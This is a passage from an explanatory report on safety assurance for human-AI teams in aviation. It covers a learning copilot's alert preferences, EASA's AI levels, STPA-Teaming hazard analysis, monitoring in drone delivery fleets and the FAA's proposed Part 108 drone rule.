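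The values alone do not determine what the copilot does, because learning software sometimes tries the option with the lower value in case it turns out better. One of the methods the researchers tried, Boltzmann selection, controls this with a number called the temperature, *T*. With the reported values, the standard formula gives

chance of withholding the alert = 1 / (1 + e^(3.30/*T*))

where 3.30 is the difference between the two values. At a temperature of 1, the copilot would withhold a wanted alert about 3.6% of the time. At 0.5, it would do so about 0.14% of the time. (The temperatures are only examples.) An assessor would need to know the temperature in service as well as the learned values.

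The decision to stop training determines which version of the copilot the assurance evidence covers. A copilot may behave differently after 50 trials than after 20, so tests of one version do not automatically apply to the other. If engineers stop when the curve looks flat, another team cannot repeat or check the decision. The curve may also be flat because the software has stopped trying alternatives. A rule that others could check might require the values to stay within a set margin for a set number of trials, from several starting points. It might then require the copilot to pass tests on errors it had not met in training.

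The copilot could instead keep learning in service, but it would then drift away from the version that engineers verified. By answering "Disagree", the pilot would both tell the copilot to keep the current sensor and make similar alerts less likely in future. Mistakenly rejecting a correct warning would therefore make the next correct one less likely too.

Unlike the scripted pilot, a real one can get tired or change their mind, so training with a real pilot would probably take more than 35 trials. The researchers also found that false alarms fell when the copilot could learn separate preferences for different types of error and phases of flight, but this requires more training. With three sensors, two intermediate ranges and, say, four phases of flight, the copilot would have 24 preferences to learn, which would take 840 trials at 35 each. Real sensor faults should be far too rare to supply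 that many, so most of the training would have to happen in a simulator.

Ganeriwala and colleagues later ran a separate experiment with all three sensors, again with a scripted pilot, and concluded that the copilot had learned the pilot's preferences. The published details are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. In their table of preferences, the pilot wants alerts about small lidar errors but not about small inertial errors. The example scores are the reverse of what the table implies, with −1.00 for alerting about small lidar errors and 0.95 for alerting about small inertial ones. There may be a simple explanation, such as a different script, but a reader cannot confirm from these figures that the copilot learned the pilot's preferences.

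### How Europe classes such a copilot

EASA classifies AI systems by how they divide decisions with people. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels. EASA's more detailed scheme splits each of the upper three levels in two.

| Class | What the AI does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyzes information in the background | No direct contact with the AI |
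| 1A, 1B | Supports what a person perceives (1A) or helps them choose (1B) | Makes every decision |
| 2A, cooperation | Makes some decisions or acts under a fixed division of tasks, and reports what it is doing | Sets the goal and oversees the AI |
| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal and can renegotiate who does what | Shares information and tasks with the AI, and oversees it |
| 3A | Runs the operation | Can intervene |
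| 3B | Runs the operation | None during the operation |

At every level, EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the AI. Developers must show that the system works within stated limits and that its training data are suitable. They must also give users explanations that suit the situation and define a workable human role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. Within Level 2, a 2A system must tell the user what it is deciding or doing, and a system at the higher 2B level must also maintain a shared understanding of the situation with the user as tasks pass between them.

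EASA's latest draft guidance describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system when no user is watching, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary. A remote person can intervene when the system raises an alert, or a separate, independent system can oversee it.

EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That question applies directly to the AHMIIAS proof, whose weak point is the assumption that the pilot will answer.

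The original copilot leaves each decision about sensors to the pilot, so that function looks like 1B. The five-second switch probably moves it to 2A. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* puts a control-tower assistant in 2A because the assistant carries out its own suggestion if the controller does nothing for a short time. A small change for an unresponsive pilot can therefore put the copilot in a class where the pilot has to oversee automatic actions.

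Contracts like those in AHMIIAS suit 2A well because they fix in advance who does what. In a 2B team, the pilot and the copilot could reassign tasks during the flight, so engineers would need contracts for each arrangement they allow and for the handovers between pilot and copilot. The EUROCONTROL paper describes the step from 2A to 2B as the point where AI becomes more than just further automation, and says that no AI system in civil aviation yet shares tasks and negotiates in this way.

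The same paper gives a more detailed list of 165 human-factors requirements in eight areas, from the design of the system to the readiness of the organisation that uses it. They come from HAIKU, a European research project, and are not EASA rules. The project applied them to three prototypes, two of which would help with problems from the European trials of solo cruise flight. One takes under a minute to suggest up to three airports for a diversion, compared with the 12 to 15 minutes a crew may need, and pilots can question its choices. The other monitors a lone pilot's heart rate, breathing and gaze for signs of startle, then highlights the instrument the pilot should look at. In two simulations of a lightning strike, it helped startled airline pilots regain control quickly. The AHMIIAS proofs cannot replace such tests with people.

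### Rules still in draft

EASA's rules for AI are not yet final. On November 10, 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

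In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which is non-binding guidance. The draft adds Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. Comments were due by August 12. The AHMIIAS copilot combines explicit rules with reinforcement learning, so EASA's guidance began to address both techniques more than three years after the project ended.

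The first AI systems to get approval will probably be much simpler. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names systems that warn when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other traffic.

Sources differ on whether a copilot could use a large language model. In the EUROCONTROL paper's interpretation, the AI Act excludes such models from safety-critical systems because they can produce made-up information. But according to the unofficial summary, EASA's draft covers language models and allows some use of ready-made ones, while strictly limiting how critical their task may be.

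Engineers would need a different method to verify a copilot of that kind for its half of the argument. The AHMIIAS translator works because Soar's rules are explicit, and a language model has no comparable list of rules to translate. Engineers could still write a contract for the copilot and prove what the team would achieve if the copilot kept it. To show that the copilot does keep it, they would need extensive tests, such as the simulated emergencies in AeroCopilotBench, or a simpler program that runs during flight and blocks any action that would break the contract.

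## Hazard analysis for teams that share control

A proof about a pilot and a software copilot covers only the requirements that someone wrote down, so engineers also need a way to find the missing ones. Engineers traditionally ask how each part of a system could fail, but this misses accidents in which every part works. Thomas, in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. When the lander unfolded its legs 40 metres above the surface, the touchdown sensors on the legs sent a momentary signal. The software shut down the descent engines, as it was required to do, and the lander hit the ground at 50 miles per hour.

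A list of component failures would miss an accident in which no component failed. Teams of people and machines have many more opportunities for accidents of this kind. For example, if a pilot leaves a decision to the software while the software waits for the pilot, neither makes it, even though both may be doing exactly what the designers intended.

### Hazards in the control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for anticipating accidents. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it from a theory that treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Handbook* covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between parts that all work, as well as those caused by broken parts.

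Analysts describe the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a person or a program, gives commands to a process and gets feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its picture of what the process is doing. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes this model as an imperfect reflection of reality that may be wrong. On the 737 MAX, for instance, the automatic trim function MCAS was a controller whose process model wrongly showed a dangerously high angle of attack. MCAS pushed the nose down, which would have been the right command if the angle had really been that high.

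The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. A collision is a loss, for example, and two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and who gets which feedback.
3. For each command, they look for situations in which it would be unsafe.
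4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, and write requirements to prevent it or limit the harm.

For the third step, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The 737 MAX crashes provide an example of each.

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | MCAS pushed the nose down although the angle of attack was normal |
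| Not given when it should be | The Lion Air crew did not set the cutout switches |
| Too early or too late | The Ethiopian crew set the cutout switches before restoring the trim |
| Too long or too short | The Lion Air crew's last nose-up corrections were too brief |

The cutout switches appear twice in the table because, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. A hazard can also arise when the command is right but the process does not respond, as when the Ethiopian crew could not get the hand wheel to work. The table is easy to fill in with hindsight, but before the crashes analysts would have had to think of these contexts themselves.

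### Nine ways to share control

Each row of the table covers one controller. But MCAS and the pilots took turns moving the same stabilizer, and much of the danger came from how their commands combined. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) set out to make STPA cover such combinations systematically. Their extension is called STPA-Teaming.

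It starts with a description of how the controllers are connected, under seven headings:

- **Type:** whether they are people, machines or a mixture.
- **Hierarchy:** whether one supervises the other or they are peers.
- **Intent:** whether they cooperate, compete or have mixed motives.
- **Connectivity:** whether each can reach the whole team, only its neighbours or nobody.
- **Information:** whether they send messages, only observe each other or have to predict what the other will do.
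- **Roles:** whether these are fixed in advance, change during the operation or are improvised.
- **Origin:** whether engineers designed the controllers together or they first meet in the field.

The researchers then identify nine dynamics, which describe what happens between controllers who work together. In an invented example, a pilot in a firefighting plane directs a drone that scouts the smoke ahead. Software aboard the drone flies it and can change its height to avoid other aircraft.

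| Dynamic | In the firefighting team |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The pilot and the software have matching pictures of where both aircraft are |
| Lateral coordination | They agree on who passes the ridge first, without either commanding the other |
| Mutually closing control loops | The drone's camera supplies feedback that the pilot needs to steer the plane |
| Shared authority | Both may change the drone's height |
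| Transfer of authority | The pilot takes over control of the drone's height, or hands it back |
| Dynamic authority | The software may decide more for itself in some phases of the flight than in others |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The pilot usually directs the drone, but has to follow its collision warnings |
| Dynamic membership | A second drone joins the team |
| Dynamic connectivity | A hill blocks the radio link for a while |

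Kopeikin and his colleagues used this scheme to classify 101 interactions in aerospace systems, from drone light shows and formation flying to concepts for drone swarms. They found examples of all nine dynamics. Systems not yet in service had more of these dynamics, on average, than those already in use.

The researchers point out that their sample was not representative. Neogi and colleagues explain that the MIT team came across most of the systems while reading about teaming, and papers on teaming probably favour designs with a lot of it. Some ambitious features may also be dropped before a concept enters service. The survey is therefore good evidence that designers want these dynamics, but weaker evidence that future aircraft will have more of them.

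### The pilot and the drone

Suppose the drone and the firefighting plane are at the same height and converging. The hazard is that they come too close. Two commands to the drone could prevent this, "climb" and "descend", and the pilot and the software can each give either one. Each has four options (neither command, only "climb", only "descend", or both), which makes 16 combinations. Kopeikin and colleagues provide a general template for listing such combinations, and the table applies it to the invented team.

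| | Software gives neither | Software: climb | Software: descend | Software gives both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot gives neither** | Gap | Safe | Safe | Contradiction |
| **Pilot: climb** | Safe | Safe | Conflict | Contradiction |
| **Pilot: descend** | Safe | Conflict | Safe | Contradiction |
| **Pilot gives both** | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |

In seven of the combinations, at least one member of the team gives contradictory commands. Ordinary STPA would find these because they are unsafe whatever the other member does. In the gap and the two conflicts, the danger depends on what both members do. The pilot can safely give no command if the software gives one, and a command to climb is good unless the other member has chosen to descend.

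A gap in control can arise when the pilot expects the software to keep the aircraft apart, as it has all afternoon, but has just selected a mode in which the drone waits for instructions. Neither acts, so the drone flies on towards the plane. A suitable requirement would be that the software must start an avoidance manoeuvre at a set distance, whatever mode it is in, if the pilot has given no effective command by then. Engineers would have to choose a distance that leaves enough room for the manoeuvre without relying on a quick response from the pilot.

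In an overlap, both members have authority over the drone's height and use it in opposite directions. The pilot sees the drone slightly above the plane and tells it to climb. The drone's sensor puts it slightly below, so the software tells it to descend. If the drone obeys each command in turn, it stays roughly where it is. The drone must therefore follow only one height command at a time, under a priority rule fixed in advance, and must immediately show the pilot which command it is following. *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) illustrates unsafe behaviour with the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, which also involved conflicting instructions.

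Timing hazards need a separate list. The template has eight orders in which one controller starts or ends a command before the other starts or ends a different one. In one of them, the software ends its climb before the pilot starts a descent. This could happen if the pilot takes control to send the drone down into the valley. The software stops climbing as soon as the pilot presses the button, but the pilot needs several seconds to select a new height. During those seconds, neither the software nor the pilot is steering the drone away from the plane. The software should therefore continue its manoeuvre until it has received a command from the pilot and confirmed that it is accepting the command.

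The requirements also have to work together. If the software keeps commanding a climb after the pilot's descent has begun, the two commands overlap, so the drone has to switch from one to the other in a single step. Engineers who wrote each requirement separately could easily miss this.

### Too many combinations

With *n* controllers and *k* commands that any of them can give, the number of combinations is

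2^(*n* × *k*)

because each controller either gives or does not give each command. Two controllers and two commands make 16 combinations, but three controllers and four commands make 4,096. Analysts would have to consider each in several contexts, and the timing would come on top of that.

Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, describes an algorithm that automates part of the work and controls this growth through abstraction, which means leaving out details until they matter. Analysts could begin, for example, by asking only which commands the team gives, regardless of who gives them. This reduces the 4,096 combinations to 16. Analysts then set aside those that cannot lead to a hazard and fill in the details of the rest.

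The pilot and the drone have four combinations at the team level: neither command, only "climb", only "descend", or both. Analysts could set aside the second and third, which would remove all six safe cells in the table. But suppose that "climb" means "climb 300 feet" and that the drone adds up the commands it receives. If the pilot and the software both tell it to climb, it goes up 600 feet, perhaps into the path of another aircraft. The team-level list omits this problem because it does not show whether one member or both gave the command. Neogi and colleagues note that more detail can expose unsafe combinations that abstraction would have removed.

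Once analysts have found an unsafe combination, they look for what could make each controller behave that way, and then for what could go wrong between the controllers, using the nine dynamics as prompts. The gap in the drone example involves a transfer of authority that the pilot has forgotten and the resulting failure of cognitive alignment. In the thesis, Kopeikin applied the whole method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not. Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, used it to study how aircraft could lose a laser link they must maintain together, and found flaws in coordination as well as failures of single components.

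### Scenarios that the model leaves out

Researchers at Iowa State University started from a limit of formal verification, which is that a model checker cannot find a dangerous situation that the model does not contain. Sun and Fleming (2022), in *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, therefore propose STPA+, a method that engineers apply before they verify the model. It also treats the system as a control structure, and it looks for three kinds of mistake that can leave scenarios out. The air-taxi copilot described in the previous section suggests a possible example of each:

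- **An incorrectly defined safety constraint.** The property that the researchers proved allowed the aircraft to keep using a faulty sensor if the pilot rejected the warning, even by mistake.
- **An improperly constrained process model.** The copilot trusted any two sensors that agreed, so its picture of the aircraft's position could be wrong if both had the same error.
- **An inadequately designed controller.** The copilot's software recommended a replacement sensor without checking that the replacement was reliable.

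A model checker could report success in the first two cases because the model would satisfy the property as written. STPA+ is meant to correct the model and the property first, so that the checker proves the right property of an accurate model.

Sun and Fleming write that the method directly derives an adequate design to verify. Neogi and colleagues say, more cautiously, that it attempts to do so. They also argue that no assurance process will ever find all the hazards of a complex system in an open environment. In the slides for the same paper, they warn that if one model is used for everything, an error in it can become a common cause of failure. If engineers use the same control structure for the hazard analysis and the proof, a controller they forgot will be missing from both.

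### Two decision loops

STPA and its extensions concentrate on commands. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) instead examines the points where information passes between a person and an AI system. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier stage of a project, and the paper recommends that engineers analyze failures of the AI while they are still designing the system.

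They build on earlier work that draws the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The loops may run at very different speeds. Wherever an action in one loop becomes something that the other observes, analysts ask two sets of questions. One is about the person, who may use the machine's output as the designer intended, use it wrongly or ignore it. The other is about the machine:

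- How often is its output acceptable, and do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same output, and can a small change in the input produce a large change in the output?
- How does it handle and report uncertainty?
- Does its performance decline gradually near the limits of the conditions it was designed for?

Larwood and colleagues analyse an invented AI assistant that recommends changes to the landing order to air traffic controllers, although they introduce their example as a command-and-control system. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency.

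In the example, a pilot asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the assistant each work out where to fit the aircraft into the sequence, and the controller then chooses between the two plans. Analysts find that the assistant's recommendation might keep changing, or that the controller might not understand it in time. They then trace the effects and causes of these failures. After a few incomprehensible recommendations, a controller may start to ignore the assistant, or may accept its advice without understanding it. The cause could be traffic at the edge of what the assistant was designed for, or that the assistant tends to revise the whole sequence whenever the data change slightly. Remedies include a safety margin around the intended conditions and monitoring how often controllers accept the advice to detect unusual patterns.

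Kopeikin and colleagues give a similar example from ordinary STPA. Software that controls a fleet of drones proposes plans to an operator, who has to approve them. If the software updates the plans too often, the operator never finishes reviewing them and may approve one that is no longer useful. Two methods with different starting points lead to much the same hazard, which gives a little support to both. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their questions are exhaustive, and intend them to supplement established work on human factors and system safety. Their example uses an invented system, so it shows how to use the method but cannot test whether the method finds the failures that would occur in practice.

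### Causes without probabilities

An assessor cannot use any of these methods to estimate how often a pilot will miss a rescue. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis on how the US Department of Defense assesses risk, describes STPA as qualitative and treats this as a strength, because people who rely on numbers tend to overlook hazards they cannot quantify. That is a reasonable defence when the task is to find hazards, but an assessor who has to set a failure limit for the automation still needs some idea of what the pilot will do.

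The methods can reduce how much the safety argument relies on the pilot. In the drone example, the requirement for the gap makes the software act if the pilot does not. The argument then depends more on sensors and software, which engineers can test thousands of times, and less on a person's reaction.

Poh's thesis shows what qualitative and quantitative studies can each contribute. It uses STPA to compare two ways of keeping air taxis apart: a central traffic management system that resolves every conflict, and a decentralised system in which the aircraft resolve conflicts among themselves. Earlier simulation studies had tried to measure the difference. In one, the decentralised system had 229% more collisions than the centralised one. In another, aircraft came too close in 3.4% of the decentralised scenarios and 3.2% of the centralised ones. These results differ too much for either to be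 a safe guide to a new design.

Poh's analysis gives no numbers, but it identifies a possible reason for the difference. In dense traffic, new conflicts keep interrupting aircraft that are trying to agree on a solution, so they have to start again and may finish too late. A central system can deal with several conflicts at once, but it can't protect anyone if its communications fail. Poh therefore prefers to let either the central system or the aircraft take responsibility, depending on the traffic. Sharing and shifting authority in this way can create gaps and overlaps, and Poh accepts that confusion over who is in charge could cancel out the benefits. Poh examines this arrangement in a second round of analysis in the thesis.

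Poh also counted the advantages and drawbacks each approach found. The STPA-based framework identified 19, including all nine from the existing studies. Five of the other ten concerned feedback and other inputs, which the studies had not covered. However, the counts are Poh's own, cover a limited number of studies and leave out their more detailed findings. The longer list is also not necessarily better, since some of the extra items may matter very little.

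Finding causes that an earlier analysis missed is a good sign, but Kopeikin's comparison has a similar weakness, because a second analysis of a system will often find something new, whatever the method. The result also depends on the analysts, who decide which controllers to include, which contexts to consider and when to stop. Neogi and colleagues report that finding new scenarios with STPA-Teaming still relied on rules of thumb, and that the researchers wanted a standard template to make it easier.

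A fairer test would give the same design to several groups of analysts, each using a different method, and compare the hazards each group lists with the problems that appear in simulation or service. Researchers have run controlled comparisons of plain STPA and other techniques for software, including in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016). A test for human-machine teams would also need to include people, because some hazards depend on what people expect from the machine.

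Trials with real teams can at least show whether the hazards exist. Simonsen and Berby, in a 2026 paper from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used a related extension called STPA-Coordination to study missions with several drones. Observations from the missions showed poor communication, unclear roles, and operators and drones working towards different goals. The team methods are designed to find such problems, but the researchers had the observations to guide them, so this was an easier test than an analysis done before the first flight would have been.

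## Delivery drones without a pilot: team monitoring and the US rules

Unclear roles are more dangerous when a few people look after many aircraft, which is how companies hope to run drone deliveries. A delivery drone carries a parcel a few miles from a depot to somebody's garden and flies back, out of sight of the depot for most of the trip. If every drone needed its own pilot, each delivery would occupy a person from takeoff to landing. Neogi and colleagues call the alternative m:N, where *m* people are responsible for *N* drones.

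One person can follow one drone throughout its flight but cannot follow 20, so software has to do the flying. Prinzel, Ellis and colleagues, in *Examining the Changing Roles and Responsibilities of Humans*, a NASA paper, describe the division of work they expect. The software plans a route that suits the battery and the airspace, flies it, and reacts by itself to a deviation or a lost radio link. The person approves the plan before takeoff, responds to alerts, works out what has gone wrong and reroutes drones when airspace closes. (Remote assistants for driverless taxis have a similar job, which the next section describes.)

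The person therefore has to solve problems on aircraft they have not been watching. Prinzel and colleagues point out that this requires enough time and a deep understanding of the system, and that the skills fade without regular use. In early NASA tests of drone traffic management, crews found it harder to understand the situation when details were missing, but they also had too many messages to read. Neogi and colleagues add that a display must give operators enough to do, because they may respond slowly if they have too little to do.

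Even a modest number of alerts can pile up. Suppose one person oversees 20 drones, and each needs help about once in 10 flight hours, for three minutes at a time. That makes two calls an hour and six minutes of work, which sounds easy. If the calls are independent, the chance that another drone needs help while the person is busy with the first is

1 − e^(−(*N* − 1) × *r* × *t*)

where *N* is the number of drones, *r* is the number of calls per drone per hour and *t* is the length of a call in hours. The chance is about 9% for 20 drones and 39% for 100. But calls will sometimes come together. A thunderstorm could affect all 20 drones at once, and at three minutes each the last one would wait 57 minutes, by which time its battery would probably be flat. The drones therefore need a safe way to land without help, however good the person is.

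### A weak battery in a cookie-delivery fleet

A team at Penn State led by Amy Pritchett studied a fault that somebody has to notice without the help of an alert. Neogi and colleagues report that the team worked out how a drone service would deliver cookies on demand, then turned the description into a computer model. The model simulates the work as well as the flights, including what information each task needs, when the task must be done and which agent does it. An agent can be a person or a machine, but the study simulated all of them.

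In the simulated day, five electric drones flew 30 missions. They made 60 flights, an average of 12 per drone, presumably with one flight out and one back for each mission. The researchers gave one drone a weakened battery. If no agent noticed, the drone would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

The researchers varied the number of agents, what each could do, and who had authority and responsibility for each task. They measured each agent's workload, the information it needed and how long all the work took. When one agent had authority over a task but another was responsible for it, the simulation could create a monitoring task for the responsible agent. For example, software might decide that a drone is ready to leave while an operator is responsible for its safe departure. The operator then also has to check the battery, and needs the readings to do so.

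Handing tasks to software may therefore save less work than it seems to. Suppose the software does five tasks before each flight, and the operator spends 30 seconds checking each one. Over 60 flights, the checks would take two and a half hours.

The team compared basic, full and extended monitoring. Neogi and colleagues do not define these terms in their account of the experiment, but the names suggest increasingly thorough checks. With a battery, for example, an operator could confirm that the software had run its test, repeat the test, or follow the battery's performance over several flights. Each check would take more time and information than the one before.

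Each of the three forms sometimes missed the weak battery or raised a false alarm. Accuracy varied greatly with which agent had which information and when the agent looked. For example, a worn battery may look normal when fully charged and show its wear only when the drone comes back with less charge than expected. An operator who checks before takeoff without the record of the last flight could miss the wear. Even with the record, the operator has to decide whether wear, a headwind or a heavy parcel caused the low charge.

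Accuracy also depends on what counts as a fault. Neogi and colleagues distinguish between whether the operation can meet its objective and whether it matches an idealised model of the process. For example, a battery below its ideal capacity may still have plenty of energy for a short delivery, so an alarm about it would be correct when judged against the model but false when judged against the objective.

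A stricter check would catch more weak batteries but also flag more healthy ones. Suppose a check catches 95% of weak batteries and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If one drone in five has a weak battery, as in the simulation, about four alarms in five are correct. If only one flight in 1,000 starts with a weak battery, fewer than one alarm in 50 is correct. A busy operator would soon learn to dismiss such alarms.

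### Skipped checks

The most important result for a safety argument concerns missed monitoring, which Neogi and colleagues note usually goes unnoticed as long as everything is going well. If an operator is late in sending off a delivery, somebody will soon ask why the drone is still on the ground, but if the operator skips a battery check, the drone leaves on time and usually comes back. Operators could get into the habit of skipping the check long before they encounter a weak battery.

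Airlines use Crew Resource Management, which explicitly requires monitoring so that crews do not drop it under time pressure. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new operations may need something similar. But a rule would not be enough, because monitoring takes effort and information, and overloaded agents put it off until it is too late to help. Designers therefore have to supply the information, and managers have to leave time for the checks.

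Agents can choose when to do some of their other work, but some tasks have to happen at a particular moment and may need two agents at once. The researchers concluded that agents must be able to communicate and to interrupt a task for something urgent. They also concluded that some monitoring will always be imperfect, because workload, timing and the way the operation unfolds all limit what a monitor can detect. A safety case that relies on a monitor therefore needs to allow for misses.

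The simulation shows that a reasonable schedule can crowd out monitoring even without boredom or misplaced trust in the software, both of which real people would bring. It does not show how often real operators would miss a weak battery, because the researchers chose the agents' abilities and the number of tasks each could handle, and they studied one kind of fault on one simulated day.

Engineers could also program the drone's software to prevent takeoff unless the battery has enough energy for the trip and a reserve, so the operator would not have to remember to check.

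### A rule that leaves out the pilot

The proposed US drone rules would move much more of the work from people to software. On August 7, 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones could deliver parcels, spray crops, survey land and support public safety at or below 400 feet. Some could weigh up to 1,320 pounds. Operators now need waivers or exemptions for such flights. Pilot Institute, a training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator with 20 waivers.

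The drone news site DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's explanation for leaving out the pilot. The agency argues that the industry has come to rely on technology to keep flights safe, partly because nobody aboard a drone can take control. The FAA would therefore make companies responsible for much of what individual pilots do now, and software would do most of the flying.

By contrast, the current rules for small drones, Part 107, make a designated pilot directly responsible for the drone and give that pilot final authority over it (eCFR, *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*).

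| | Part 107, now | Part 108, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Final authority | Remote pilot in command | Operations supervisor, for all the operator's drones |
| Who oversees the flight | The same pilot | Flight coordinator |
| FAA pilot certificate | Required, after a knowledge test but no flying test | Not required for either role |
| Control | Often by hand | Simple commands to the software |
| Flights beyond sight | Only with a waiver | Routine, in areas the FAA has approved |

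The operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority" over the safety of every drone, almost the same words that the current rules use for a pilot. But the supervisor would not fly the drones or even oversee each flight. In a company with 100 drones, the software would fly them, the coordinators would watch them and the supervisor would be responsible for all of them. In the Penn State simulation, each of these mismatches between who is responsible and who does the task would create work for a monitor.

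The company would decide whether a supervisor had enough training, experience or expertise. Coordinators would need any training their job requires and at least five hours of supervised experience with the particular drone model within the past 12 months. Neither role would require a medical certificate, and the government would largely leave it to employers to judge competence. The Transportation Security Administration would check people in both roles for security risks.

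Five hours is not long if most flights go well. At the earlier example's rate of one call for help per 10 flight hours, a trainee watching a single drone for five hours would have a 61% chance of seeing no calls. Companies could stage problems in training instead, and a good simulator session might teach more than many uneventful hours of flying.

Coordinators would oversee flights and intervene if necessary, but only through simple commands, such as a change of speed, height or heading. They could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen but not a joystick. They could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with 10 hours of continuous rest before each workday and one day off a week. These limits should reduce fatigue, but they do not prevent the loss of attention that Bainbridge described.

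Some flights might have no coordinator. The FAA lists both roles as requirements for higher-risk operations, but according to DroneXL, the proposal requires a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions do. If the FAA accepted a design that did not need a coordinator, nobody would have to watch the drone.

Manufacturers would also state how many drones one coordinator may oversee, and the FAA would judge each company's plan to fly several drones at once. The basic permit for parcel delivery would allow a fleet of up to 100 drones, but that cap doesn't limit how many drones each person watches. In Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, industry experts complain that the proposal is sometimes inconsistent about how much supervision it requires.

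A ratio of 20 drones to one coordinator implies that one person can notice and handle every problem the drones cannot handle themselves. To justify it, a manufacturer would need to know how often the drones need help, how long each problem takes to solve and how often problems coincide. It would also need trials with coordinators who have only the required experience, because skilled test staff might handle a larger fleet than ordinary employees.

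### What the machines have to do instead

The proposal replaces pilots' skills with requirements for the aircraft and for data services. Drones would have to stay stable in normal and abnormal conditions, including when equipment fails or the weather changes. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards and declare that they comply, and the FAA would accept this declaration in place of a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would also have to test and inspect each drone they build.

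Companies called automated data service providers could help keep drones apart. Before a flight, they would compare its planned route and times with those of other flights and resolve any conflicts. During the flight, they would check that each drone kept to its plan. The FAA would approve the providers, and a delivery company could act as its own provider. An assessor would then want to know whether one software error could affect both the drones and the service meant to keep them apart.

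The proposal has five categories of population density, with more requirements where there are more people on the ground. Flights in the third category and above would need an approved way of resolving conflicts between planned routes. Flights in the fourth would also need an operating certificate, which involves a closer FAA review and a safety management system. All drones would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, but only those in the fifth category would have to avoid aircraft that do not.

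### A pilot who cannot see the drone

Nearly 3,100 people and organisations commented on the proposal, according to *Part 108*, an article by the helicopter industry association VAI. The FAA said that more than half of the comments concerned which aircraft should give way, as reported in AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

Drones currently give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposed change described in Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), a drone would still give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcast its position using the standard ADS-B Out radio system or an approved alternative. It would also give way to any crewed aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that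 did not broadcast its position would have to give way to the drone.

To do that, its pilot has to know the drone is there. But the proposal would not let drones use ADS-B Out, and crewed aircraft cannot receive the separate identification signal that drones send. The pilot would have to spot the drone by eye. A helicopter flying at 100 knots covers 300 metres in about six seconds, so a pilot who first saw the drone at that distance would have little time to react.

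The drone might not detect the helicopter either, since most drones would need to detect only aircraft that broadcast. This resembles the gap in control in the previous section's firefighting example. The drone keeps flying because it has priority and has detected nothing, and the pilot does the same because no other aircraft is in sight. The proposal thus depends on a human mitigation (an action by a person that prevents an accident), but that person is outside the drone operation and may not know about it.

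The National Agricultural Aviation Association warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Groups representing firefighting, agricultural and balloon pilots worked with the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association on shared suggestions, according to that association's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*. These pilots routinely fly low, and a balloon pilot can do little to avoid a drone. Police and other government aircraft also sometimes fly without broadcasting their position.

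Pilots could keep their priority by carrying an approved device, possibly a portable one. DroneUp, a drone company, opposes giving drones priority over aircraft without such equipment, and wants the FAA to require it in all crewed aircraft. This requirement would make existing airspace users pay for the equipment, but it would give the drone's software something to detect. It would not help a pilot whose device had failed.

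### Manual control as a backstop

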